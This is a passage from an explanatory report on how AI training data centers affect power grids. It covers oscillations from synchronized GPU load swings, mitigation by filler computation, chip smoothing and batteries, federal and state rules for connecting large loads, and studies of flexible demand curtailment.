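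A single 328 MW swing has little effect on a big grid, but repeated swings can be dangerous. When Virginia lost 3,869 MW of load in July 2026, the Eastern network's frequency rose by 0.092 Hz. If the effect scales proportionally, a 328 MW swing would move it by about 0.008 Hz.

### How a repeated swing builds up

Generators joined by transmission lines behave somewhat like weights joined by springs. After a disturbance they oscillate at certain natural frequencies, and the motion dies away at a rate called damping. If a disturbance repeats at one of those frequencies, each repetition adds to the motion left over from the last, and the oscillation grows until damping removes as much energy per cycle as the disturbance adds. Engineers call this a forced oscillation. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) attributes its severity to the grid's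 damping, the size and frequency of the power swings, and the data center's location.

Choukse and colleagues list the ranges in which parts of the system resonate:

| Frequency | What oscillates |
|---|---|
| Below 1 Hz | Strong regions of the grid joined by long transmission lines |
| About 1 to 2.5 Hz | Units in the same plant, or neighboring plants |
| About 7 to over 100 Hz | Sections of a turbine-generator's shaft, which twist against one another |

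The measured range for training, 0.2 to 3 Hz, covers much of the first two rows. The paper also warns about shafts, which repeated twisting can fatigue or break, but by its own list those start at about 7 Hz. Training can still reach them, because an abrupt, square-edged swing contains smaller components at multiples of its main frequency. For a swing of size S, with chips computing for a fraction d of each cycle, the size of the nth component, measured from the average, is

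amplitude = (2S / nπ) × |sin(nπd)|

If the 328 MW swing repeats once a second, the chips compute 80% of the time, and power changes instantly between its high and low levels, the 1 Hz component is 123 MW and the 7 Hz component is 28 MW. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) uses the same 80% for 100,000 H100s and gets a 66.7 MW swing with a main component of 24.9 MW. Mughees and colleagues add that some exchanges between chips repeat every 25 to 50 milliseconds, which would put the main component at 20 to 40 Hz.

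### What has happened on real grids

The clearest evidence that one source can disturb a whole network comes from a faulty gas plant in Florida. In January 2019 it began to oscillate, with a magnitude of about 200 MW, and stopped only when the unit went offline. Choukse and colleagues say this caused no serious disruption. Jensen and colleagues describe what appears to be the same event as an oscillating load that damaged generators hundreds of miles away, which is probably a mistake. The main component of the 1 GW example would swing by 245 MW from peak to trough, so a single campus could match the Florida plant's oscillation.

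The evidence about data centers themselves is thinner. Choukse and colleagues write that several utilities have documented the effects of synchronized computing, but they cite a 2019 NERC document, which predates the industry first noticing the problem in 2023. Dominion recorded an oscillation at about 14.7 Hz that lasted for months in 2022 and 2023 and traced it to one Northern Virginia campus. Training probably wasn't the cause, because that frequency is well above the main range for training and Mughees and colleagues discuss the oscillation together with instabilities in power converters. Ko and Zhu refer to monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says it issued its May alert after observing sudden load reductions and "significant oscillations that occur in seconds", but gives no locations or sizes.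 None of these accounts describes a training run setting off a large oscillation across a region.

The physical damage so far has been at or near the data centers. Malik (2026), in *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, reports for Bloomberg that batteries, generators and cooling systems are failing or wearing out early. According to Carrier Management (2026), which carried the same investigation, gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis cracked, and batteries were then installed there to smooth the swings. The account of the cracks comes from one unnamed person, and SpaceX, xAI's parent, did not respond to requests for comment. The account is plausible because a few on-site turbines have to absorb a swing that a public grid spreads over hundreds of plants.

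### What the simulations show

Ko and Zhu ran synthetic training loads through simplified models of the western and northeastern North American grids, with 179 and 140 connection points. No measurements from the next generation of sites were public, so they assumed that demand dips between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second and that chips compute for 55 to 80% of each cycle. Oscillations were stronger when the dips stayed within a narrower range of frequencies and when individual sites were larger. Dispersing the sites could also strengthen the oscillations, because each location can excite a different natural frequency of the grid. This complicates siting, because dispersal also reduces the load that one fault can disconnect.

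In *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads*, Gupta and Kekatos (2026) calculate how much a site's demand can vary while grid frequency stays within safe limits. For a run that starts or stops, they model the grid's generators as a single spinning mass and find which combinations of load size, from 50 to 500 MW, and ramp time keep the frequency within those limits. For steady swings, they limit the frequency components jointly, so a site that varies more at one frequency has to vary less at others. The results held up in a more detailed model of the western grid. Gupta and Kekatos argue for stricter limits than the 0.2 to 0.5 Hz deviations NERC usually allows in emergencies, because training runs go on every day.

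Oscillations die out more slowly on a weak local grid. In a simulated 1 GW data center that Mughees and colleagues describe, cutting the strength of the grid connection to a third lowered the damping ratio of the main voltage oscillation from 0.227 to 0.150, but the site stayed stable throughout.

### Keeping the chips busy

The quickest remedy for power swings is software that gives the chips filler arithmetic whenever real work pauses. Choukse and colleagues built one such program, Firefly, which checks each GPU's activity every millisecond and fills the gaps with matrix multiplications. It slowed training by less than 5%, but it took up many processor cores, and if the filler program crashed, it could crash the training job too.

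*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler design that Meta tried on a 150 MW data center with 83,000 GB200 chips. The filler runs all the time and backs off when it detects that it is competing with real work. It can draw up to about 800 watts per chip, against an operating limit of 1,020 watts. On a training cluster spanning the region, it removed the swings caused by training and reduced performance by less than 3%. Engineers switch it on with a single setting. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program, which Oracle chose partly because engineers could test it quickly on real jobs with existing machines.

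The drawback is wasted electricity. In the 1 GW example, filling dips that take up 20% of the time would use an extra 66 MW on average, about 7% more and enough for some 54,000 American homes.

### Smoothing in the chip

NVIDIA's GB200 can do much of this smoothing in hardware. An operator sets how fast a chip's power may rise and fall, a minimum power level while a job is running, and how long the chip stays at that level after work stops. Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on real chips with an artificial on-off load and a floor of 65% of full power. They then simulated a 90% floor, the highest the chip allows, on the production trace, and energy use rose by 10.5%.

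Even with that floor, chips' draw can still vary by 20% of full power, because they may briefly exceed their rated power by at least 10%. The paper concludes that a job could not meet the 10% limit this way, but it assumes that GPUs draw all the job's power. At the 1 GW site, 20% of the GPUs' 410 MW is 82 MW, which would fit within the 100 MW allowance if nothing else in the servers varied much.

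The feature also wears out. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five-year life, while Oracle says the smoothing built into some newer NVIDIA racks lasts one to two years, depending on use. Neither source is neutral, because NVIDIA helped write the first estimate and Oracle was promoting its own software.

### Storage in the rack

Storage can smooth the swings without wasting the surplus power, by charging when the chips pause and discharging when they resume. If the 1 GW site dipped for 4.4 seconds out of every 22, batteries would need to hold only about 0.3 megawatt-hours to flatten its demand completely. But they would have to charge at 262 MW and go through 1.4 million cycles a year. This may partly explain why, according to Bloomberg, some smoothing batteries need replacing within weeks or months.

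NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a rack that combines energy storage with power caps and filler work. According to Jensen and colleagues, the rack's capacitors cover interruptions of up to about 60 milliseconds, but most dips between batches last longer. Their design, EasyRider, adds a battery that responds directly to the rack's current, so it keeps working if the software fails. It spread an 80% drop in power over tens of seconds, but the prototype was rated at 10 kilowatts and a modern rack uses more than 100.

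Choukse and colleagues rate rack storage as the most expensive of the three methods they compare, but also the least wasteful of energy. Storage large enough to soften the start and end of a whole run would rarely be used, so they recommend combining rack storage with smoothing in the chip.

### Batteries at the site

A battery installed where the site connects to the grid can protect the grid without changes to the servers. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) simulates a battery for slow changes in power and a supercapacitor, which stores less energy but reacts faster, for quick ones. On the northeastern grid model, they reduced the worst-affected generator's frequency swing from 0.0151 to 0.0013 Hz, though even the larger swing is small compared with the emergency limits.

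Jensen and colleagues object that a site battery leaves the equipment inside the site exposed to the swings, has to be sized for the full site from the start, and creates a single point of failure. They are promoting a rival design, but their point about exposed equipment is hard to dispute. The battery might also reduce the site's grid draw at peak times, which would help pay for it.

### Do swings hold up connections?

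Jensen and colleagues say that utilities have recently turned down some data center projects because of the instability that training can cause, but they don't name the projects. There is stronger evidence that utilities impose extra conditions on data centers. Choukse and colleagues describe utility specifications that limit how fast demand may change, how much it may vary in the short term, and how much of that variation may occur in a sensitive frequency range, such as 0.1 to 20 Hz. Gupta and Kekatos find that such limits are sparse and inconsistent, even among utilities in the same region. The engineering association IEEE is drafting a common standard, P4200.

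In a May 2026 alert, NERC asked planners to collect each site's fastest expected ramp in megawatts per minute, a unit that could easily obscure a one-second dip. NERC also said that converting a site from, for example, data storage to AI training should prompt a new review. That review takes time, as does arguing over a limit the utility has not yet written down. The fixes take much less time than building a transmission line, which ATC says takes 18 months or more, because Meta's fix works on chips already in place. Power swings are therefore unlikely to explain much of a multi-year wait where a site also needs new lines or transformers.

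## How are the rules for connecting large loads changing?

FERC has standardized how large power plants connect to the grid, but a data center's connection still depends on the local utility and the state. Federal officials have been trying to close this gap since October 2025. They have settled some of the new rules, but FERC has not yet decided on several of the most ambitious ones.

### Why loads had no federal rulebook

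FERC issued its standard procedures for connecting generators in 2003 and overhauled them in 2023. It claims authority over these connections because it regards them as part of interstate transmission service. But data centers and factories buy electricity at retail, and the Federal Power Act leaves retail sales to the states. According to *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026), this division assumed steady growth in demand and little direct dealing between big customers and power plants, but data centers have upset both assumptions.

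PJM studies generators that apply to connect, but it has no load queue and relies on utilities to report big new customers for its demand forecast. According to RTO Insider, PJM's market monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to establish that PJM could refuse large loads. Backers of the complaint called PJM's right to review utilities' requests "little more than a rubber stamp". FERC denied the complaint.

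### The Energy Secretary's proposal

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a proposal for national rules on connecting loads of 20 MW or more, about the size at which FERC's procedures for large generators begin. He wanted standard procedures and contracts, and a way for developers to file one request for a data center and a power plant together. He also asserted FERC's authority over any large load that connects directly to the interstate transmission grid, according to the law firm White & Case.

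FERC asked for comments and received more than 3,500 pages. It then took up the problem region by region instead of proposing the national rule that many people had expected.

### Data centers beside power plants

FERC was already dealing with a narrower problem in PJM, where some developers want to co-locate data centers with power plants by connecting them on the plant's side of its grid connection. PJM's rules did not make clear what grid service such a site needed or what it should pay. On December 18, 2025, FERC found those rules "unjust and unreasonable", the legal test for ordering a change, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers*.

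PJM's standard product, network service, is for customers that may draw their full demand at any hour. FERC ordered PJM to offer three alternatives:

| Service | What the customer gets |
|---|---|
| Interim non-firm | Power when the grid has room, until upgrades are complete and the customer moves to network service |
| Firm contract demand | Firm service up to a chosen limit, while the site's own plant covers the rest |
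| Non-firm contract demand | Service up to a chosen limit, which PJM may cut before it cuts firm customers |

A 500 MW data center beside a 400 MW gas plant could reserve 100 MW of firm service and rely on the plant for the rest. It could also reserve 400 MW of non-firm service for plant outages, or reserve none and cut its demand when the plant is down.

FERC settled many of the terms in a second order on June 18, 2026, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). Customers may reserve any amount of non-firm service, including zero, and it must cost less than firm service. A customer with firm contract demand cannot switch to non-firm service for five years, because PJM will have bought generating capacity on its behalf. Every site needs equipment that keeps its power draw within the agreed limit. PJM wanted to end a customer's service the first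 time it failed to cut demand when told to, but FERC allows this only after a second failure.

The orders also change how PJM counts generators on a customer's side of the meter. Previously, customers could subtract any amount of this generation from their demand before paying for transmission. A 300 MW site with 300 MW of generators could therefore appear to need nothing from the grid, though it might draw power from it whenever a generator failed. Customers can now subtract at most 50 MW at any one location, with exceptions for contracts in place by December 18, 2025, and for some factories that stop when their generators do.

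PJM proposed to start the three services on June 1, 2029, to allow time to change its software and fit them into its capacity market. FERC called the matter urgent and told PJM to consider an earlier date. PJM has not set one, so no one can use the services to connect yet.

### A 90-day study in the Southwest Power Pool

On January 14, 2026, FERC accepted new SPP rules for "high impact large loads", which are sites of at least 50 MW on lines above 69 kV or at least 10 MW on lower-voltage lines. According to Climate Solutions Law, a legal blog, such a site must send SPP hourly demand forecasts, allow remote disconnection and change its demand by no more than 20 MW a minute. If SPP applies that limit to swings within a training run, an AI site will need storage or filler work. The 328 MW drop in the earlier 1 GW example would have to take 16 minutes instead of less than a second.

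SPP also created a fast process for connecting power plants that serve these loads. The plant has to connect within two substations of the load, and its output normally can't exceed the load's forecast demand for that hour. Because the power stays local, engineers have less of the network to check. They finish the main study in 90 days and any restudy in 30 to 60 days. The developer pays double the usual fees and deposits, up to $500,000 in study deposits for a plant above 500 MW.

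The connection expires five years after the plant opens. To stay connected, the owner has to go through the ordinary generator queue, so a careful developer would apply there well before the deadline. SPP does not let the fast requests raise costs or trigger restudies for plants already in that queue.

### Orders to six grid operators

On June 18, 2026, the day it settled the PJM terms, FERC responded to Wright's proposal by ordering PJM, MISO, SPP, CAISO and the operators for New York and New England to justify or change their rules for large loads. These six operators serve nearly two-thirds of US electricity demand. FERC suggested a threshold of 50 MW on lines above 69 kV, which could exclude a 30 MW data center that Wright's proposal would have covered. The orders do not cover Texas or the regions without such an operator, including much of the Southeast and West.

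FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, wrote that separate orders would be quicker than a national rule, according to Linklaters (2026). Wilson and Li add that separate orders are also harder to challenge in court because they apply only to operators FERC already regulates. Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the administration wanted more.

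FERC asked for changes in five areas:

- **Studies.** Operators should have a clear process for large loads. FERC suggested studies of 60 to 90 days, with deposits that rise as a project advances.
- **Costs.** A customer should commit to a minimum payment toward its upgrades, even if it uses less power than planned or never arrives.
- **Co-location.** Operators other than PJM need rules for sites that share a connection with a plant.
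- **Flexible loads.** Customers willing to limit their use of the grid should have services that reflect this.
- **Nearby generation.** Operators should study a load and a plant that serves it together, as SPP does.

Majkut and colleagues scored the six operators in five areas, and only 6 of the 30 scores were plausibly good enough. No operator was likely to pass in all five areas. CAISO has no formal application process because the companies that own California's lines handle requests from loads. MISO's data center capacity has grown by 43% a year since 2020, and MISO acknowledged that its rules gave it no consistent way to evaluate large loads.

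The operators had until August 17 to respond but could ask for up to 90 more days, according to NASUCA's *FERC ANOPR Interconnecting Large Load* (2026), a presentation for state consumer advocates. A full extension would move the deadline to mid-November. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find their own (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

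### Why FERC rejected most of PJM's plan

PJM's capacity auctions were falling short, which was a more immediate problem. On August 13, 2026, it asked FERC to approve a way to connect data centers before the region had enough power plants for them. A new large load could bring its own new capacity, usually by contracting for a new plant or battery. A load that didn't could still connect but would have to cut its demand or switch to backup generators when supplies ran short. These cuts would come before PJM called on some of the customers it already pays to reduce demand, according to POWER Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*.

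PJM planned to divide power cuts among its zones in proportion to each zone's new load without matching capacity. Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation* explains that states and utilities would then divide each zone's share among customers, so PJM would not choose which data centers to cut. Suppose new loads across PJM lacked 4 GW of capacity, with half of that shortfall in one zone. If PJM needed a 1 GW cut, that zone would have to cut 500 MW.

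On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads because it intruded on state authority and appeared to be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). The day before, the Department of Energy had urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation they need, in *Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026). Federal officials want data centers to pay for new plants, but FERC would not let PJM cut off those that don't, at least under this plan.

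### Where federal authority ends

The argument for federal authority is that a large load affects the cost and reliability of the interstate grid much as a power plant does, and FERC already regulates how plants connect. Interconnection studies determine which upgrades the grid needs, and the cost of those upgrades goes into transmission rates that FERC has to keep reasonable. Wright's proposal also relied on the Supreme Court's 2016 decision in FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association, which upheld FERC's rules on paying customers to cut demand even though those rules affected the retail market.

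Data centers usually buy power from a local utility, and states decide which companies may serve them and what they pay. Supporters of state authority argue that connecting a customer is part of that service, and that it can't easily be separated from questions the Federal Power Act leaves to states, such as where to build power plants. They see generators as different because most sell power wholesale, which the federal government regulates. In their view, a federal right to connect could commit a state's utilities to serving customers and leave the state to decide who pays the costs.

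FERC has tried to take a middle course between these positions. Its June orders mostly concern the transmission service that a utility takes on a data center's behalf, so the customer under FERC's rules is usually the utility rather than the data center. FERC claims exclusive authority over the terms of that service, the studies and the cost of network upgrades, but leaves retail rates, plant siting and the division of costs among retail customers to the states.

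In 2025 FERC rejected a filing from Tri-State, a power supplier for rural utilities in the West, because parts of it seemed to intrude on retail rates. NYISO (2025), New York's grid operator, pointed this out in its comments on Wright's proposal. The difference between the PJM decisions is probably that a co-located customer chooses non-firm transmission, while the August plan would have imposed power cuts on retail customers because the region lacked power plants.

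Courts may set the boundary between federal and state authority differently. Opponents can now challenge the December 2025 order, as amended in June, in federal court. A ruling that connecting a load is a retail matter could undermine the June orders too, because they rest on similar reasoning.

### The filings of November 16

Five grid operators submitted proposals (Patel 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). The missing operator may be New York's, which said in July it was aiming for March 2027 (Day Pitney).

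The biggest change is PJM's proposed Fast Energization process (PJM, 2026), which would study new power plants and transmission service for large loads together, in one year instead of two. Developers would get early results, then have to show sooner that they had the money and were ready to build. States would see which upgrades each data center made necessary, so they could charge it for them. The process would also include an interim service for loads waiting for upgrades.

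In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, John Miller (2026) argues that this "mega queue" would slow down both plants and customers. He works for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, whose members would have to use it. His concern is reasonable, because PJM has no load queue today and the plan would in effect create one. A data center that now waits only for its utility might also have to wait for PJM's next study. In a larger group, there are also more projects that could withdraw and change the costs of the others.

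The other operators focused on flexible loads, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and cost transparency (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). The own-capacity rules are the riskiest of these because FERC rejected PJM's version in October. MISO told FERC in July that it was preparing a parallel study process for large loads and a connection agreement for plants that send no power to the grid.

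These proposals are all pending in early December 2026. PJM asked for a 60-day comment period and a decision within 120 days, by March 16, 2027. In a separate filing, it asked FERC to make its ride-through rules for data centers effective on January 16.

### Texas

Texas can settle these matters on its own, because ERCOT is mostly outside FERC's authority and the state legislature governs both its wholesale and retail markets. Senate Bill 6, the 2025 law that set the study fees described earlier, also imposes a duty much like the one in PJM's rejected plan. Customers of 75 MW or more that connect after 2025 must accept being cut off when ERCOT orders emergency outages. Before ordering outages, ERCOT can require those with enough backup generation to run it or reduce their demand.

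On the day FERC issued its six orders, Texas regulators approved the process for Batch Zero, a group of projects that ERCOT will study together. This should avoid the delays of handling requests one at a time, and it lets ERCOT divide the available capacity among all the projects at once. ERCOT expected to start in the summer of 2026, but the governor ordered an audit in August. Developers who missed this group can apply for Batch 1 in the summer of 2027, so even a project that is ready to build may wait months to enter a study.

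### What could shorten the wait

Faster studies help less than their prominence suggests. The 500 MW site in Wisconsin faced 6 to 18 months of planning and 48 to 60 months of construction. Replacing the planning with a 90-day study would save 3 to 15 months, less than a quarter of the total. PJM acknowledges that power plants and lines are not being built fast enough, and that the speed of its studies is the part its planners can influence.

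Interim service could save years by letting a site start before the construction is finished. In the earlier substation example, the N-1 criterion limited a new data center to 400 of the 500 MW it wanted until the utility added a fourth line. The substation could carry the full 500 MW when all three existing lines were working, so under interim service the data center could use all of it from the start, provided that its equipment shed 100 MW almost instantly if a line failed. How often it would have to cut its load depends on the local grid.

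Studying a plant and a load together can also reduce the construction needed. If engineers study a 500 MW plant and a nearby 500 MW data center separately, they may plan some lines to carry the plant's power away and others to bring power to the data center. Studied together, the two need much less new transmission, although the data center still needs a supply when the plant is down. SPP's fast process takes advantage of this. PJM has a separate fast track for up to ten large generators a year, which FERC approved in June 2026. PJM had accepted four projects by mid-November. These plants will ease the regional shortage only once they are built, and turbines are scarce.

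Requiring larger deposits and proof of readiness mostly moves serious developers ahead of speculative ones in the queue. It also prevents some restudies, but it adds no power lines or plants. Studying requests in batches has much the same effect, though it can also help planners see where one new line would serve several sites. Requiring large loads to bring their own capacity shortens waits for everyone only if that capacity would not have been built otherwise. If a data center signs a contract with a plant that would have opened anyway, the data center moves up the queue, but the region is as short of power as before.

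## Can data centers connect sooner by agreeing to cut demand?

Average demand on American grids is only a little over half of peak demand, because utilities build plants and lines to meet demand in a few extreme hours. A data center that cut its demand in those hours could use capacity that stands idle the rest of the year, and its utility might not have to build anything before connecting it. Canary Media, drawing on a Department of Energy report based on interviews with dozens of utilities, writes that utilities can often serve a new data center for about 350 days a year and need a solution for the other 15.

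### How much room the grid has

Most of the debate starts from an estimate by Duke University researchers in *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025). They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that cover 95% of the country's peak demand. They assumed each area could serve the highest summer and winter demand it had seen in those years. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted any demand above those peaks as a cut the new customers would have to make.

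| Share of the new load's annual energy cut | New load the grid could take | Hours a year with some cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 |

A 1 GW site running at full power all year uses 8,760 GWh, and 0.25% of that is about 22 GWh. The site could meet the requirement by shutting down for 22 hours, running at half power for 44 hours, or cutting a quarter of its demand for 88 hours. The Duke average of 85 hours therefore implies an average cut in demand of about a quarter. Each cut lasts 1.7 hours on average.

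The biggest omission is the network. A new load can overload a nearby line even when the region stays under its peak, so Norris and colleagues warn that their figures don't show how much could connect without new lines. The figures also leave out limits on how fast power plants can start and change output. Norris and colleagues point out that the true room could be larger because planners keep reserves above past peaks. However, PJM has already fallen short of its reserve target.

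### The worst hours

An average cut of a quarter includes much deeper cuts in some hours. Suppose a grid can serve 100 GW, existing customers use all of it in the worst hour of the year, and new data centers add 5 GW of demand. In that hour, the new sites can't draw any power from the grid. When existing customers use 98 GW, the new sites have to cut 3 GW, or 60% of their demand.

*Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026) examines these hours with a model that balances hourly supply and demand across 16 US regions. The model keeps power plants and storage at 2024 levels, adds 10 to 150 GW of constant load and places that load where it needs the fewest cuts. Two of the three authors work for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the utility industry funds.

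| New load | Share of energy cut | Average hours with some cut | Regions that need a cut above 90% in some hour | Longest event in any region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 GW | under 0.1% | 2 | 7 of 16 | 3 hours |
| 50 GW | under 0.1% | 16 | 14 of 16 | 8 hours |
| 100 GW | 0.5% | 146 | 15 of 16 | 43 hours |
| 150 GW | 1.5% | 459 | 15 of 16 | 137 hours |

The energy figures are close to Duke's. The depth of the cuts matters more to a data center, because a site that can cut only a quarter of its demand would fall short in the worst hours almost everywhere. *Large-Load Demand Flexibility as Virtual Storage* (2026) makes a less demanding assumption, that a large load's power always stays above the minimum needed to keep its process running.

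How often data centers would have to cut demand also depends on where they are built. EPRI expects data centers to add 49 GW of peak demand between 2024 and 2030. Johnson and colleagues compared companies' announced sites with the places where the grid has the most room. Companies plan about 13 GW in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, but their model places less than 4 GW there. If companies build at the announced sites and no new power plants are added, data centers in that region would face cuts in more than 550 hours a year, spread over 88 events.

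A coalition that includes Google, NVIDIA and the software company Emerald AI launched in September 2026 to promote faster connections for flexible sites. It says flexible operation could fit roughly 100 GW onto the existing grid. Johnson and colleagues put the practical total at about half that, even with ideal siting. They call their results upper bounds because the model leaves out power lines within regions and uses only one year of weather data. However, one of their assumptions lowers the estimate. The model assumes that no region had spare capacity in 2024, but PJM's auction for the year starting that June secured more than its target reserve margin.

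Relying on existing plants also raises costs for other customers. At 75 GW of new load, wholesale energy prices are 4% higher than they would be if companies could build new plants, and at 150 GW they are 28% higher. But flexibility can save money by reducing how much new capacity a region has to build. In a 2026 follow-up from Duke's Nicholas Institute, Ross and Ewing estimate savings of tens of billions of dollars over the next decade.

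### Six sites with real lines

*Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), a study that Google paid for, includes the local lines that the national studies leave out. It uses one PJM utility's network model and operating data to simulate adding a 500 MW data center at each of six real locations, one at a time.

Two sites near the 500,000-volt network could take the full load immediately. At the other four, the network could guarantee only 154 to 326 MW at all times, but it fell short of the site's full demand for 7 to 35 hours a year. The longest shortfall lasted 4 or 5 hours at three of these sites and 16 hours at the fourth. Regional shortages of generation added about 32 hours of shortfall a year at every site, in two or three events.

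The study's main result, that flexible sites reach full power three to five years sooner, follows largely from its assumptions that an ordinary connection takes two years and major upgrades take five to seven. The flexible sites also have to buy generating capacity for the part of their demand that the grid guarantees, because PJM has none to spare. Brancucci and colleagues estimate that new solar, wind and similar projects could supply about 158 MW of accredited capacity per site within two years. One site needed 202 MW of on-site gas generators to make up the difference.

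### Ways to cover a cut, and what they cost

A data center can keep computing on its own power during a cut, or it can compute less.

The batteries that protect servers usually run for seconds or minutes. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies only large site batteries as able to run for hours. Covering a 1 GW site through an 8-hour event would take 8 gigawatt-hours of storage, which would cost $1.6 billion at an assumed price of $200 per kilowatt-hour. Brancucci and colleagues combined smaller batteries with other measures. Their most constrained site had about 150 MW of four-hour batteries, 50 to 60 MW of gas generators and the ability to cut a quarter of its computing for 20 hours a year.

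**Backup generators.** Most sites already own diesel generators. Fuel to supply 22 gigawatt-hours a year would cost around $6 million, at about 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour and $4 a gallon, but air-quality permits may limit how long the generators can run. Johnson and colleagues add that a site that has to buy generators competes with utilities for the same scarce equipment.

A data center can cut its demand by sending users' requests to another site, if that site has spare chips and the model is already loaded there. The spare chips are the main cost.

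**Slowing or pausing chips** needs little new equipment, but the company loses computing time. Brancucci and colleagues estimate an AI data center's revenue at $4 million to $12 million per megawatt per year. At their middle figure of $8 million, a 1 GW site that lost 0.25% of its computing would lose $20 million in revenue a year. That is cheaper than buying batteries for the whole site, though it excludes any penalties the company owes its customers.

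### Trials on working clusters

Emerald AI, which sells software that controls a cluster's power, has run the best-documented trials, together with Nvidia, EPRI and several utilities. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun et al., 2025) describes one in Phoenix in May 2025 on 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs. Two local utilities each asked for a 25% cut in power use lasting three hours, with 15 minutes to ramp down and no surge afterward.

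The team labeled each job by how much slowdown it could tolerate over several hours: none, 10%, 25% or 50%. The software then lowered the chips' power limits, paused jobs or gave them fewer chips. It met the power target in all 33 experiments and kept every job within its slowdown limit. It did not slow real-time services.

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo et al., 2026) reports a five-day trial in London on a cluster of 96 newer GPUs that drew 130 kilowatts. National Grid and EPRI sent requests to cut power based on real events, such as the surge in demand when television viewers switch on kettles. In a surprise test modeled on a 2019 lightning strike, the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other tests it held cuts of 10 to 40% for two to ten hours, while high-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed.

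The same team tested moving work between two clusters of 80 GPUs each, in Virginia and Chicago. They limited the Virginia chips' power for three hours, and a load balancer sent some requests to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kilowatts. Virginia's users would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for a response to begin. A benchmarking tool generated the requests, though Williams and colleagues call them live traffic.

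These trials show the controls work, but only at a tiny scale. The London cluster drew about as much power as one modern rack, and a 1 GW site draws nearly 8,000 times more. The Phoenix team measured only the GPUs' power. GPUs use about 410 MW at a 1 GW site, so cutting their power by 25% would reduce the site's grid draw by roughly 100 MW, plus any savings from cooling and other equipment. In a larger test that involved equipment other than GPUs, the developer Verrus used a 70 MW test facility at a national laboratory to show fast cuts and a smooth switch to running without the grid, according to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*.

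Colangelo and colleagues also write that cutting about 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for 100 GW, but the Duke figures don't support this. At 98 GW, the new sites would have to cut demand in 177 hours, and by more than 25% in 71 of them.

### Why training is hard to interrupt

In the trials, the software could slow less urgent jobs to protect important ones. A campus devoted to one training run has no lower-priority jobs to slow. Because its chips work in step, the operator has to slow or stop the whole run.

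Slowing chips saves power only up to a point. In *Battery-Assisted Operation of Hyperscale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage Interconnection Practices*, Lu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve to measurements of A100 chips. By that curve, a chip that runs 17% slower uses 29% less power, and slowing it further saves almost nothing. In Phoenix, moderate power limits slowed pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, more than they slowed fine-tuning or answering requests.

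A deeper cut means stopping the run. If the power goes off, the run loses any progress since its last checkpoint, because that progress is held only in the chips' memory. Lu and colleagues simulated a site with 250 MW of computing equipment and a 400 MWh battery on a standard test network, using Australian prices, demand and weather from January 2026. The site could shut down only at hourly checkpoints, but the grid operator changed its power limit every 15 minutes and sometimes cut it to zero.

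On one congested day, a battery cut the time the site had to stop from 7.75 hours to one hour. The battery also let the operator commit, a day in advance, to 38% more work. Over the month, the site missed its promised output on 17 days without the battery and on 5 days with it. Even without the battery, the misses averaged less than 0.05% of the promised work.

How much the site needed its battery depended on how often the run saved its progress. With checkpoints every 30 minutes, the site could usually stop in time and barely used the battery. With hourly checkpoints, the battery had to supply more than 180 MW for 45 minutes until the run could stop, and with checkpoints every two hours it had to last for an hour. The site also cooled its halls from 26 to 18 degrees Celsius before one period of congestion, then mostly turned off the cooling and used the power for computing.

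Assuming fixed checkpoint times may be too strict, because the Phoenix software could make a job save its progress immediately before pausing. But the largest job in that trial used 64 GPUs, and none of these trials stopped and restarted a run on hundreds of thousands of chips. If SPP applied its limit of 20 MW a minute to such a stop, a 1 GW site would need 45 minutes to shed 900 MW.

### What companies have agreed to

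Google has reduced non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska, the Southeast, Europe and Taiwan, according to Norris and colleagues. In August 2025 Google announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority that extend these reductions to machine learning. Pacific Gas and Electric has a pilot that connects large customers sooner if they agree to cut demand when local equipment is at capacity.

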